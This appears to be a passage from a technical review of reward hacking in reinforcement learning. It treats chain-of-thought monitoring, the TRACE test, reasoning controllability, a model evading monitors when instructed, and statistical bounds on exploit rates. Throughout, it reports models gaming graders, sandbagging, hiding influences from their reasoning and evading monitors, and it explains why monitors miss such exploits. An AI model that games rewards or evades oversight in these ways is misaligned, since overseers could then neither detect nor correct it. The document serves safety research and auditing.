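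A policy's actions often don't show their purpose, but its reasoning may show, for instance, why it searched a project's history. The reasoning can also reveal flaws in the environment that nobody had listed, which a search for known warning signs can't find. For example, if the reasoning includes a remark that the grader seems to check only the number of rows in a table, the monitor can report that weakness without a rule for it.

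The method works only if the policy reasons in text. Wong and colleagues ran their LeetCode experiments with reasoning mode off, so a monitor would have had only the code to read.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning favors reasoning that helps the model reach a high-reward answer, so the text should contain work that the answer depends on. Training also gives the model no incentive to keep a bad plan out of the text, as long as developers don't penalize anything written there.

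A model's written reasoning doesn't have to include every step to be monitorable. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, point out that a model may skip "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication without confusing a monitor that knows it too. Monitoring fails if the relevant information is missing or if the monitor can't understand it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure both by having a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models received high ratings for their reasoning on difficult benchmarks. However, a complete and readable derivation would rate highly even if the model had taken its answer from a leaked answer key.

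### OpenAI's monitorability evaluations

OpenAI defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of a model's behavior. Its suite of 13 evaluations covers 24 environments and uses three types of test.

| Type of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
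| Process | Choose a problem with few possible solution paths | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Choose a task where they can measure a property of the output, such as reward hacking | Whether the output has that property |

The metric combines the monitor's true positive rate (TPR), which is its recall, with its true negative rate (TNR), which is 1 minus the false-positive rate:

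$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags by coin flip scores 0.25. The metric doesn't account for how common the property is, so a monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms. A monitor with true positive and true negative rates of 0.9 scores 0.81, but if only 1% of episodes contained exploits, about 92% of its flags would be wrong.

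Intervention tests need an extra step, because nobody can tell whether a hint influenced a particular answer. Suppose a model chooses a certain option with probability $p_0$ without a hint and $p_1$ with a hint that points to it. The difference is the *total effect*. The share of hinted choices that the hint must have caused is then at least

$$R = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

If the monitor detects the hint's influence in a share π of the hinted choices, its TPR counts as π/R, capped at 1. With $p_0$ = 20% and $p_1$ = 60%, R is two-thirds, so a monitor that detects the influence in 30% of the hinted choices has a TPR of 0.45.

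This standard is lenient because a monitor that flagged two-thirds of the choices would get a perfect TPR even if it flagged the wrong ones. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that such experiments rarely provide reliable true negatives, because a model that didn't choose the hinted option may still have reacted to the hint, for instance by avoiding that option.

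OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they read the model's reasoning than when they read only its actions and final outputs. Giving the monitor more computing time also helped more when it could read the reasoning. Most frontier models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". However, monitorability was very low on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

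Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match the capability of a larger model that reasoned little, and was easier to monitor. This approach takes more computing time. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose during the early steps of reinforcement learning and then changed little as training continued. OpenAI acknowledges that two runs can't rule out a decline at larger scales.

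Guan and colleagues traced an apparent decline late in a run to a statistical error in one evaluation, which tested for *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance by a model). They had sampled each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and had kept every problem where the estimated total effect was above zero. By chance, about half of the problems with no real effect will have an estimate above zero, and the monitor's score then drops for missing sandbagging that never happened.

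The corrected method uses 18 of the 30 samples in each condition to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect, and the other 12 to calculate the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems showed one, which is too few to report a result. The apparent decline was therefore noise, but the run provides no evidence that a monitor could still have detected sandbagging after that point.

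OpenAI also tested follow-up questions. After a model answered, the researchers asked, for example, whether it had used the hint, and the monitor read the model's reasoning about that question. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned little the first time. Reading only the model's reply to the question helped less. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. Developers could limit the extra computation by asking follow-up questions only in suspicious episodes.

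### Measuring how early an answer passes

A policy can write a plausible derivation for an answer it took from somewhere else. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a test that looks for such cases without interpreting the reasoning text. It assumes that an exploit usually takes less reasoning than doing the task.

1. A program cuts off the policy's reasoning at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
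2. At each point, it adds a marker that ends the reasoning and makes the policy answer immediately.
3. The grader scores these early answers. In math, the researchers draw five answers at each point and average their rewards. In code, they draw one and use the share of test cases it passes, or full credit if it exploits the planted flaw in the grader.
4. The program plots the average reward against the fraction of the reasoning that the policy was allowed to keep, and calculates the area under the curve.

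If $r(f)$ is the expected reward after a fraction f of the reasoning, the score is

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 r(f)\,df$$

If early answers fail until the policy has written 80% of its reasoning and pass from then on, the score is 0.2. If they pass from 10% onward, the score is 0.9. An episode counts as a hack if its score is higher than the policy's average score before training.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, giving each one a planted flaw to exploit.

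| Task | Where the flaw is | Planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Prompt | The correct answer appears, disguised as a problem ID |
| Math | Grader | Any negative number passes |
| Code | Prompt | A solution appears, with an instruction not to cheat and to admit using it |
| Code | Grader | Any program that contains `else` passes |

The TRACE paper counts an answer as a hack if it passed only because of the flaw. To check this, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or graded the output again without the flaw. They compared TRACE with monitors that read the model's reasoning. The monitor was a 72-billion-parameter model for math and a 32-billion-parameter model for code.

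When Qwen2.5-3B trained with a leaked answer in every math prompt, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, while the monitor leveled off near 0.7. The monitor mostly relied on logical errors, which appear when a derivation has to end at an answer it doesn't support. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1, because the policy wrote convincing reasoning for solutions it had copied. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 in math in the more realistic case where only part of the training data had a flaw.

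Another experiment made the leaked answer harder to use, for instance by writing 12 as 3 × 3 + 3. Training took longer, but the models learned to exploit every version. The 72-billion-parameter monitor detected exploits when the hints required the most calculation, because the models had to write the calculation down. It often missed exploits of plain hints, which a model could simply copy.

TRACE can also help locate an unknown flaw. The researchers split episodes into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model how the clusters differed. The model correctly identified the problem IDs, but failed to do so when the episodes were grouped by the monitor's verdicts instead.

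These flaws were simple, and TRACE should do worse when exploiting the grader takes a lot of reasoning. For example, the agent that built a lookup table to pass as a C compiler may have needed as much reasoning as an honest attempt. A policy is also most likely to discuss such elaborate exploits in its reasoning, so TRACE and reading the reasoning complement each other.

TRACE may also raise false alarms as the policy improves. A policy that has learned to solve a problem quickly but keeps writing will pass early without exploiting any flaw. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this with questions that have no flaw, but they did not test the correction. If the policy already exploits a leaked answer before training, the threshold starts too high and TRACE misses later hacks. The test doesn't work on a policy that stops reasoning altogether, as the smallest model did once it had learned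 the `else` exploit.

### Exploits without a visible plan

A policy may exploit a flaw without planning to, as seems to have happened with most early exploits in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment. It may also treat an exploit as the intended solution, in which case its reasoning describes ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a milder case from coding tasks that no model can solve honestly. GPT-6 Astra often presented its workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, said more openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment. A monitor that judges whether the work does the task is more likely to catch these exploits than one that looks for an intention to cheat.

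Gradual changes in style are also hard to detect, because reinforcement learning can make a rewarded phrase more common without the policy ever reasoning about it. No single episode then contains a decision for a monitor to report. This helps explain why the fixed monitors in CHERRL missed three of the six onsets, although they could read the reasoning. Similarly, the math policies that exploited the negative-number flaw reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. These hacks were especially hard for the monitor to distinguish from honest work.

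A language model processes all of its input for each word or word fragment it writes, so information in the input can also influence an answer without appearing in the text. Many researchers expected this to matter less on hard tasks, where the model can't reach the answer without writing out its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues tested this idea on four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families.

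One task was to diagnose patients from their symptoms, laboratory values and personal details. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then removed one detail at a time to measure each detail's total effect. Among correct answers that needed reasoning, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and one clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

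The likely explanation is that a model can need its reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. For instance, it may have to convert the laboratory values step by step but take the patient's sex into account in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable once the property itself requires many consecutive steps. This fits the results with leaked answers, where the monitor caught exploits that required calculation but missed those that required only copying. However, a patient's sex can be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, so the experiment shows that models can leave influences unmentioned but doesn't show that they hid misconduct.

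New architectures may let models do more of their reasoning outside the text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing each piece of text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would follow Astra and extend the technique until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all.

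### How well models can control their reasoning

If a model could control what it writes in its reasoning, it could leave out what a monitor needs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported how well 13 reasoning models could control theirs. The test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. *Controllability* is the share of attempts in which the reasoning follows the instruction.

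*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested whether models follow instructions about how to reason, such as to work through a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with this kind of instruction only 5% of the time, and scores across models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and still failed to follow it. They were much better at following such instructions in their visible answers.

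Larger models had somewhat higher controllability, and telling models they were being monitored raised it slightly. Longer reasoning lowered it. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of reinforcement learning, so more training seemed to make that model's reasoning harder to manipulate. The test is only a proxy, because following a user's instruction about capital letters differs from hiding a plan to exploit a grader.

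### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, Astra's results were much less reassuring. OpenAI compared controllability for chains of thought of similar length, because short ones are easier to control. Among those with 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. OpenAI didn't restrict the March scores to one length, so they aren't directly comparable with these figures, but the differences between the three models are large.

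OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also reports that the model is less monitorable than Sol and that its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower for Astra at most lengths, and monitors that read both the reasoning and the actions generally scored lower too.

Most of the decline in the reasoning-only scores comes from shorter chains of thought, including more that are empty or nearly empty. At the same medium effort setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment. In several environments, the gap largely disappears when the two write equally long reasoning, but this doesn't help a monitor in a training run, which can read only what the policy writes. In two environments, Astra remained harder to monitor even with long reasoning. In one of these, which asks health questions,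 adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

Monitors given only the models' actions scored higher for Astra than for Sol, but this was only partly a real improvement. In two environments, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another, the score was higher because Astra was worse at hiding a forbidden side task.

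OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade monitors. The model could underperform on purpose without being detected, even by monitors designed to catch this, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tests. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that was built for the specific sabotage test and could see both its reasoning and its actions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, and concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't require written reasoning. But Astra can do many more of these tasks than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

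OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra otherwise behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's lower monitorability could account for part of the difference, since the monitor may have missed more of its misbehavior.

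The cause of the higher controllability is still unknown. Unlike in earlier models, controllability rose markedly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that the architecture is not responsible. As controllability increased, so did Astra's ability to do tasks without written reasoning.

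## What each kind of audit bounds

An audit that misses some exploits can still be useful evidence, as long as developers know roughly how much it misses. If the audit finds nothing, they can calculate how common exploits could be before that result would be surprising. Auditing before training and monitoring during it limit different quantities.

A static audit bounds the share of environments that a given attacker can break. Training-time monitoring bounds the exploit rate of the policies that developers monitored. The two figures can differ widely. Before training, an attacker could have broken every puzzle in the LeetCode environment, but Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers.

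### No exploits in a sample of environments

As an illustration, suppose developers have 100,000 environments and draw 300 of them at random. An attacker tries to exploit each one and always fails. If the attacker could break a share p of all the environments, the chance of drawing n that it can't break would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

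The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For n = 300 the bound is about 1%, so the attacker might still be able to break up to about 1,000 environments in the portfolio. If it could break more than that, the chance of a clean sample would have been below 5%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a classic discussion of it in a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that observing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the calculation in reverse and finds that it takes 299 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1% with a 5% chance of error.

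The formula treats the draws as independent, although developers would not draw the same environment twice. *SignalCount* (2026), which uses a similar bound to count rare records in a large collection, notes that this makes the bound slightly too cautious. If the attacker does break something, an exact method called the Clopper-Pearson interval replaces the rule of three. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes its use on language models. One success in 300 attempts would raise the upper bound from 1% to 1.6%.

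The bound applies only to the collection that developers sampled, and the remaining flaws may all be in one part of it. Suppose one supplier provided 500 of the 100,000 environments. A random sample of 300 would have a 22% chance of including none of them, and all 500 might share the same flaw. Developers can avoid missing a supplier by sampling from each one separately.

An attacker also overlooks some flaws. If it breaks only a share s of the flawed environments, the bound becomes 3/(ns). Rajan's weaker attacker broke about 39% as many tasks as the stronger one, which suggests a rough value for s. With that value, if the attacker breaks none of 300 environments, the bound is about 2.6%, or 2,600 environments in the portfolio. Counting all 35 tasks that the stronger attacker broke over three runs lowers s to 31% and raises the bound to 3.2%. Flawed tasks that neither attacker broke would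 raise it further.

Recall can be much lower for flaws the attacker doesn't look for. Rajan's persistent attacker beat none of 61 science graders, which would give an upper bound of about 5% if they were a random sample of such tasks. But five graders accepted corrupted outputs, and four of those were among the 61. The 5% is still a fair upper bound on the share of graders that this attacker can beat, but it would be too low for the share that are flawed.

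### Clean answers from an untrained model

Auditors can instead sample ordinary answers from the model before training, which takes less work than running an attacker. At the 0.09% exploit rate in *Steering RL Training*, a sample of 500 answers would contain no exploit 64% of the time (0.9991⁵⁰⁰). The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.6% on the exploit rate. This bound is correct, but it applies only to the untrained model. After training on the same environment, 93% of the model's answers were hacks or attempted hacks.

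A sample large enough to rule out even one exploit would be impractical. A run of 51,200 answers has less than a 5% chance of containing an exploit only if the exploit rate stays below about one in a million. Showing that the untrained model meets this standard would take about three million clean answers, sixty times as many as in the run. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk of AI agents, cites 1993 work on the same problem of how many trials it takes to demonstrate a very small failure probability.

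An attack can provide far more evidence per attempt than an ordinary prompt. Kaur explains that a clean result is more informative the less likely it would be if the system were unsafe. In one of her hypothetical examples, a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single clean attempt then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With ordinary prompts that elicit harm at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same shift would take about 4,400 clean results.

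By the same logic, an attacker that succeeds equally often against sound and flawed graders provides no evidence about whether a grader is flawed. This could happen if an audit counted the attacker's honest solutions as exploits.

### No flags during training

A monitor flags an exploit with a probability equal to its recall, r. If exploits make up a share p of the episodes, each episode has at least a probability of pr of getting a flag. After n episodes without a flag, the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is therefore

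$$p \approx \frac{3}{nr}$$

The table shows the bound for an illustrative record of 10,000 clean episodes.

| Recall | Upper bound on the exploit rate | Exploits among 10,000 episodes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 300 |

An audit with zero recall puts no bound on the defect rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check whose recall may have been close to zero. The check decided whether conversations with a food-ordering agent passed, and it flagged none of 100. Human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, missing all 23 is compatible with a recall of up to 13%. Even at that recall, flagging none of 100 conversations would be compatible with a defect rate of up to 23%.

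The check missed the defects largely because of how the company had built it. It reacted only to crashes, missing responses and a few fixed rules, and ignored the ratings from a judging model. In a set of 220 conversations, the judging model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, yet all 220 passed. The recall that matters is therefore that of the whole process, including whether a flag reaches someone who acts on it. (The preprint comes from a company, and the 23 defects rest mainly on one analyst's review.)

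Developers can estimate a monitor's recall by giving it known exploits, but even if it catches all of 20 planted exploits, its true recall could be as low as 86%. Accounting for uncertainty in both recall and the sample of episodes, at an overall confidence of 95%, raises the bound for 10,000 clean episodes from 0.03% to about 0.044%. The recall estimate also depends on the planted exploits resembling the ones the policy will use.

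Episodes are also not independent, because exploits probably cluster on particular puzzles. In the worst case, either all 16 answers to a LeetCode puzzle contain an exploit or none do. The 10,000 episodes then count as only 625 independent observations, and the bound at perfect recall rises from 0.03% to about 0.5%.

The bound for a single environment is much weaker than the bound for a whole run. If a perfect monitor flags none of 100 episodes in one environment, the exploit rate there could be as high as about 3%. A LeetCode run of 51,200 answers covers 992 puzzles, so each puzzle gets about 52 answers. If the monitor flags none of them, the run-wide exploit rate would be below 0.006%, while the bound for any one puzzle would be about 6%. To be 95% confident in the bounds for all 992 puzzles at once, developers would have to raise each bound to about 17%.

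If developers restart the count after every flag and wait for 300 clean episodes in a row, they will eventually get them even at an exploit rate well above 1%. Restarting is reasonable only after a repair has changed the environment.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the combined probability of all failure types that nobody has seen yet. The bound stays valid however long testing continues. It could help developers who have fixed the known exploits and want to know how often new kinds might appear. The researchers evaluated it by sampling from a fixed collection of 4,961 sessions, for which they could calculate the true probability. Training has no such fixed collection, because each update changes which exploits the policy is likely to produce.

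### When the monitor flags episodes

Most monitors raise some false alarms, so a long run will rarely be free of flags. If φ is the false-positive rate, the expected share of flagged episodes is f = rp + φ(1 − p). Solving for the exploit rate gives

$$\hat{p} = \frac{f-\varphi}{r-\varphi}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judging models. In practice, developers don't know r and φ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a calibration set, a sample whose correct verdicts are known.

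As an illustration, suppose the exploit rate is 0.1% and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, 10,000 episodes would give these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 9 | 1 |
| Legitimate episodes | 100 | 9,890 |

Only about 8% of the 109 flags are real. With a flag rate of 1.09%, the formula gives the correct exploit rate of 0.1%, but only because the assumed false-positive rate is exact. If developers believed the false-positive rate was 0.9%, they would estimate an exploit rate of 0.21%. If they believed it was 1.1%, the estimate would be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) also describes this known weakness of the method. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 labeled legitimate episodes.

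The number of false alarms in 10,000 episodes also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10, which is more than the nine real flags. Even if developers knew the monitor's error rates exactly, they couldn't reliably distinguish an exploit rate of 0.1% from zero in a sample of this size.

They can get a better estimate by reading all 109 flagged episodes. If they confirm nine exploits, dividing by the recall of 0.9 gives an estimate of ten, with a 95% upper bound of about 17. The false-positive rate doesn't affect this estimate, only how much they have to read. At this exploit rate, most flags would be real only if the monitor's false-positive rate were below about 0.09%.

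The estimator's denominator, r − φ, is Youden's J, the statistic that Zarov and colleagues used to repair their cryptography grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small. With a recall of 3% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rate would move the estimated exploit rate by 5 points.

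The correction also assumes that the monitor has the same error rates on the calibration set and in the run. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers, using error rates from 164 labeled pairs. None of the labeled pairs compared two human reviewers. The researchers say it is plausible that the same error rates apply to pairs of human reviewers, but that this is untested.

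This assumption can fail during training. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, one monitor caught 68% of the hacks in the data used to build it but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Dividing the flag rate by 68% would therefore have underestimated the exploit rate by more than half.

### Flaws that both audits miss

Recall is hard to measure partly because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. If two audits examine the same environments, the overlap between their findings can help estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals.

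Suppose, again as an illustration, that one audit finds 60 flaws, another finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The second audit found a third of the flaws on the first list. If it also found a third of all the flaws, its 40 findings imply a total of 120:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{20} = 120$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of flaws that each audit found, and $m$ is the number found by both. The audits together found 80 different flaws, so about 40 remain. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula to estimate how many deaths were missing from both official and church records. The formula multiplies the number of cases found only in the first source by the number found only in the second, then divides by the number found in both. For the two audits, this gives 40 × 20/20 = 40 remaining flaws.

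The estimate assumes that the lists are independent and that every case has the same chance of being found (*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*). The second assumption almost never holds, because some flaws are more obvious than others. The next table shows an illustrative case with 50 easy flaws and 150 hard ones, where the two audits find flaws independently within each group.

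| | Flaws | First audit | Second audit | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Hard | 150 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The totals for the two audits are the same as before, so the formula again gives 120, although there are 200 flaws. The second audit still found a third of the flaws on the first list, but it found only a fifth of all flaws. The overlap overstates how thorough the second audit was because easy flaws make up half of the first list and only a quarter of the total. Flaws that neither audit could find would not affect the estimate, however many there were.

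The three runs of Rajan's stronger attacker show the same bias on a small scale. They broke 28, 29 and 28 tasks. Together they broke 35 different tasks, 29 of them in at least two runs, so any two runs shared about 24 tasks on average. An estimate from two runs would therefore be about 34 hackable tasks, fewer than the 35 that the three runs found. Repeated runs of one model also tend to miss the same tasks, so the real total is probably higher still.

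Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with disease registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low when a case in one source is more likely to appear in another, and recommends at least three sources. More sources help detect this dependence, but they don't reveal cases that all of them miss. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives a minimum of four inspectors.

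The estimated total can also be too high, because an audit that looks for shortcuts and one that looks for loose tolerances may produce lists that barely overlap. Rajan's one-shot attacks broke none of the five science graders that accepted corrupted outputs. Those two checks had no overlap, so the formula would divide by zero.

Comparing a static audit with training-time monitoring is also difficult because developers normally repair whatever the static audit finds before training starts. The monitor can't find those flaws again, so there is little or no overlap between the two sets of findings. Developers can avoid this by running two static audits before making any repairs.

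### Calculating the reward advantage

How strongly training encourages a policy to exploit flaws depends on how much more reward exploitation earns than honest attempts. Counting the flaws doesn't measure this advantage, which is 2.4 points in the LeetCode environment when honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. A monitor can reduce the advantage by penalizing the episodes it flags.

Wong and colleagues calculate the effect of a monitor that gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of episodes. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, passing the tests adds 3.0, and a flag from the monitor subtracts 3.0. Honest attempts succeed 35% of the time.

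- A hack passes every time and gets a flag 90% of the time, so it earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8 points on average.
- An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25 points, where the last term is the cost of false alarms.

The advantage of hacking is therefore −0.45 points. (The paper describes the false alarms as affecting only correct attempts, which would give honest attempts about 1.45 points. The published figure of 1.25 fits penalties on a tenth of all honest attempts.)

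If the penalty equals the reward D for passing the tests and s is the success rate of honest attempts, the advantage is

$$D\,\bigl[(1-s)-(r-\varphi)\bigr]$$

Hacking thus gets more reward on average than honest attempts do whenever honest attempts fail more often than r − φ, which is again Youden's J. The monitor in this example has a J of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the table applies the formula to it with D = 3.0.

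| Success rate of honest attempts | Advantage without a monitor | Advantage with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 0 |
| 35% | 1.95 | −0.45 |
| 80% | 0.6 | −1.8 |

A negative average advantage for hacking over the whole training set can hide a positive advantage on the hardest puzzles. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same puzzle, so the losses from hacking on easy puzzles don't cancel the gains on hard ones.

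These averages show the direction of the pressure more reliably than its strength, because GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation. They also depend on the monitor's errors being random, so that a policy can't learn which exploits the monitor tends to miss.

### From a clean record to no advantage

A clean monitoring record puts an upper bound on how much reward the policy gained from exploits. For example, if the exploit rate is at most 0.03% and an exploit is worth at most 3 extra points, exploits added no more than 0.0009 points to the average reward. An environment with a clean record can still offer a reward advantage, because the advantage depends on what an exploit would earn if the policy used it, which a record without exploits can't show. In the LeetCode environment, the advantage was already 2.4 points before training, when a sample of 500 answers would probably have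 contained no exploit.

A static audit's result bears more directly on the advantage. If at most 2.6% of environments are flawed and exploiting one is worth 2.4 points, a policy that exploited all of them would gain at most about 0.06 points per episode, averaged over the portfolio. Developers could lower this average by adding sound environments, but the policy would still gain 2.4 points in each flawed one. Because GRPO compares answers within an environment, the 2.4-point gain is a better guide than the average to what the policy will learn there.

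Hundreds of training steps without an exploit are some evidence that the policy could not reach a profitable one, and this evidence gets stronger with more training. A policy that can reach a profitable exploit will probably try it at some point, and GRPO will then tend to make it more common.

Experiments with known flaws suggest that this evidence can be weak. On the easier LeetCode set, hacking earned about 1.5 extra points at the start of training, yet it never took over in four of the ten unmonitored runs by Wong and colleagues. A developer who had only one of those runs would have had a 40% chance of seeing no takeover, even though every puzzle was flawed. Extending the runs on this set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference. In CHERRL, the policy failed to exploit two of the eight planted biases, although the bonus was available throughout.

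Neither kind of audit covers later policies. With 256 episodes per step, a perfect monitor that flags nothing in the latest step bounds the current exploit rate at about 1.2%. Pooling the last ten steps lowers the bound to 0.12%, but most of those episodes come from older policies, and behavior can change quickly. Prime Intellect's planted word spread to about half of the answers in roughly 20 steps. A static audit can also become outdated, because the policy may learn to find exploits that were too difficult for the attacker.

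A policy may also notice a flaw and not exploit it, perhaps because it is trying to do the task as intended or because it expects someone to be watching. Unless its reasoning mentions the flaw, the record then looks the same as one from a sound environment. Kaur notes in passing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect, but this is only indirect evidence that a policy would pass up an exploit during training.

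GRPO can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never uses, so in either case the flaw does no harm during that run. But it remains in the environment, and the next model trained there may exploit it, so developers have reason to look for it before they reuse the environment. They would need an attacker to find it, because an attacker has instructions to exploit any flaw it notices.

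## When training pressure acts on the monitor

Suppose a training run ends with almost no flags from its monitor. The argument that exploits were therefore rare has three premises:

1. The monitor flagged few episodes.
2. The monitor had high recall when developers measured it, either before the run or on planted exploits.
3. Training has not changed that recall.

The training log supports the first premise and a calibration test supports the second, but neither is evidence for the premise that recall stayed the same. The bound of 3/(nr) from the previous section also depends on that premise, because developers measure r at one time and apply it to a policy that has since changed. If training favors exploits that the monitor misses, recall falls during the run, and the monitor can flag fewer exploits even as the policy uses more of them.

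### More exploits and fewer flags

Suppose the monitor catches 95% of a policy's visible exploits and 5% of its hard-to-see ones. The table gives shares of all episodes and leaves out false alarms.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible exploits | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard-to-see exploits | 0.1% | 2% |
| All exploits | 1.1% | 2.01% |
| Exploits that the monitor flags | 0.96% | 0.11% |
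| Overall recall | 87% | 5% |

The monitor's flags fall to about a ninth of their earlier level while exploits nearly double. Developers who still assume that the monitor catches 87% of exploits will estimate an exploit rate of 0.13% late in training, about a sixteenth of the true rate.

In this example, the monitor still catches each kind of exploit at the same rate as at the start, and only the mix of exploits has changed. Repeating the original calibration test could therefore miss the problem. If the planted exploits were all visible, the monitor would again catch 95% of them.

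The rewards in the LeetCode environment show why the mix might change this way. Suppose developers subtract 3.0 points from every flagged answer. A visible exploit then earns 3.5 − 0.95 × 3.0 = 0.65 points on average, which is less than the 1.1 points for an honest attempt that succeeds 20% of the time. A hard-to-see exploit still earns 3.35 points. If the policy produces a hard-to-see exploit now and then, GRPO will reinforce it, even if the policy has no information about the monitor.

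The monitor's recall on a single kind of exploit can also fall if the policy gradually changes how it writes that exploit until the monitor no longer detects it. Wong and colleagues use *monitor evasion* for any case where a model learns to respond in ways that specifically lower the monitor's accuracy.

Pressure of this sort can arise in four ways, two of which developers may not notice.

| Source of pressure | What it favors |
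|---|---|
| Developers penalize flagged episodes | Exploits that the monitor misses, because they keep their reward |
| Developers discard flagged episodes | Exploits that the monitor misses, because the policy still learns from them |
| A grader sees the policy's reasoning by accident | Reasoning that the grader likes, whatever the policy does |
| Developers change environments or choose checkpoints until the flags stop | Environments and checkpoints whose exploits the monitor misses |

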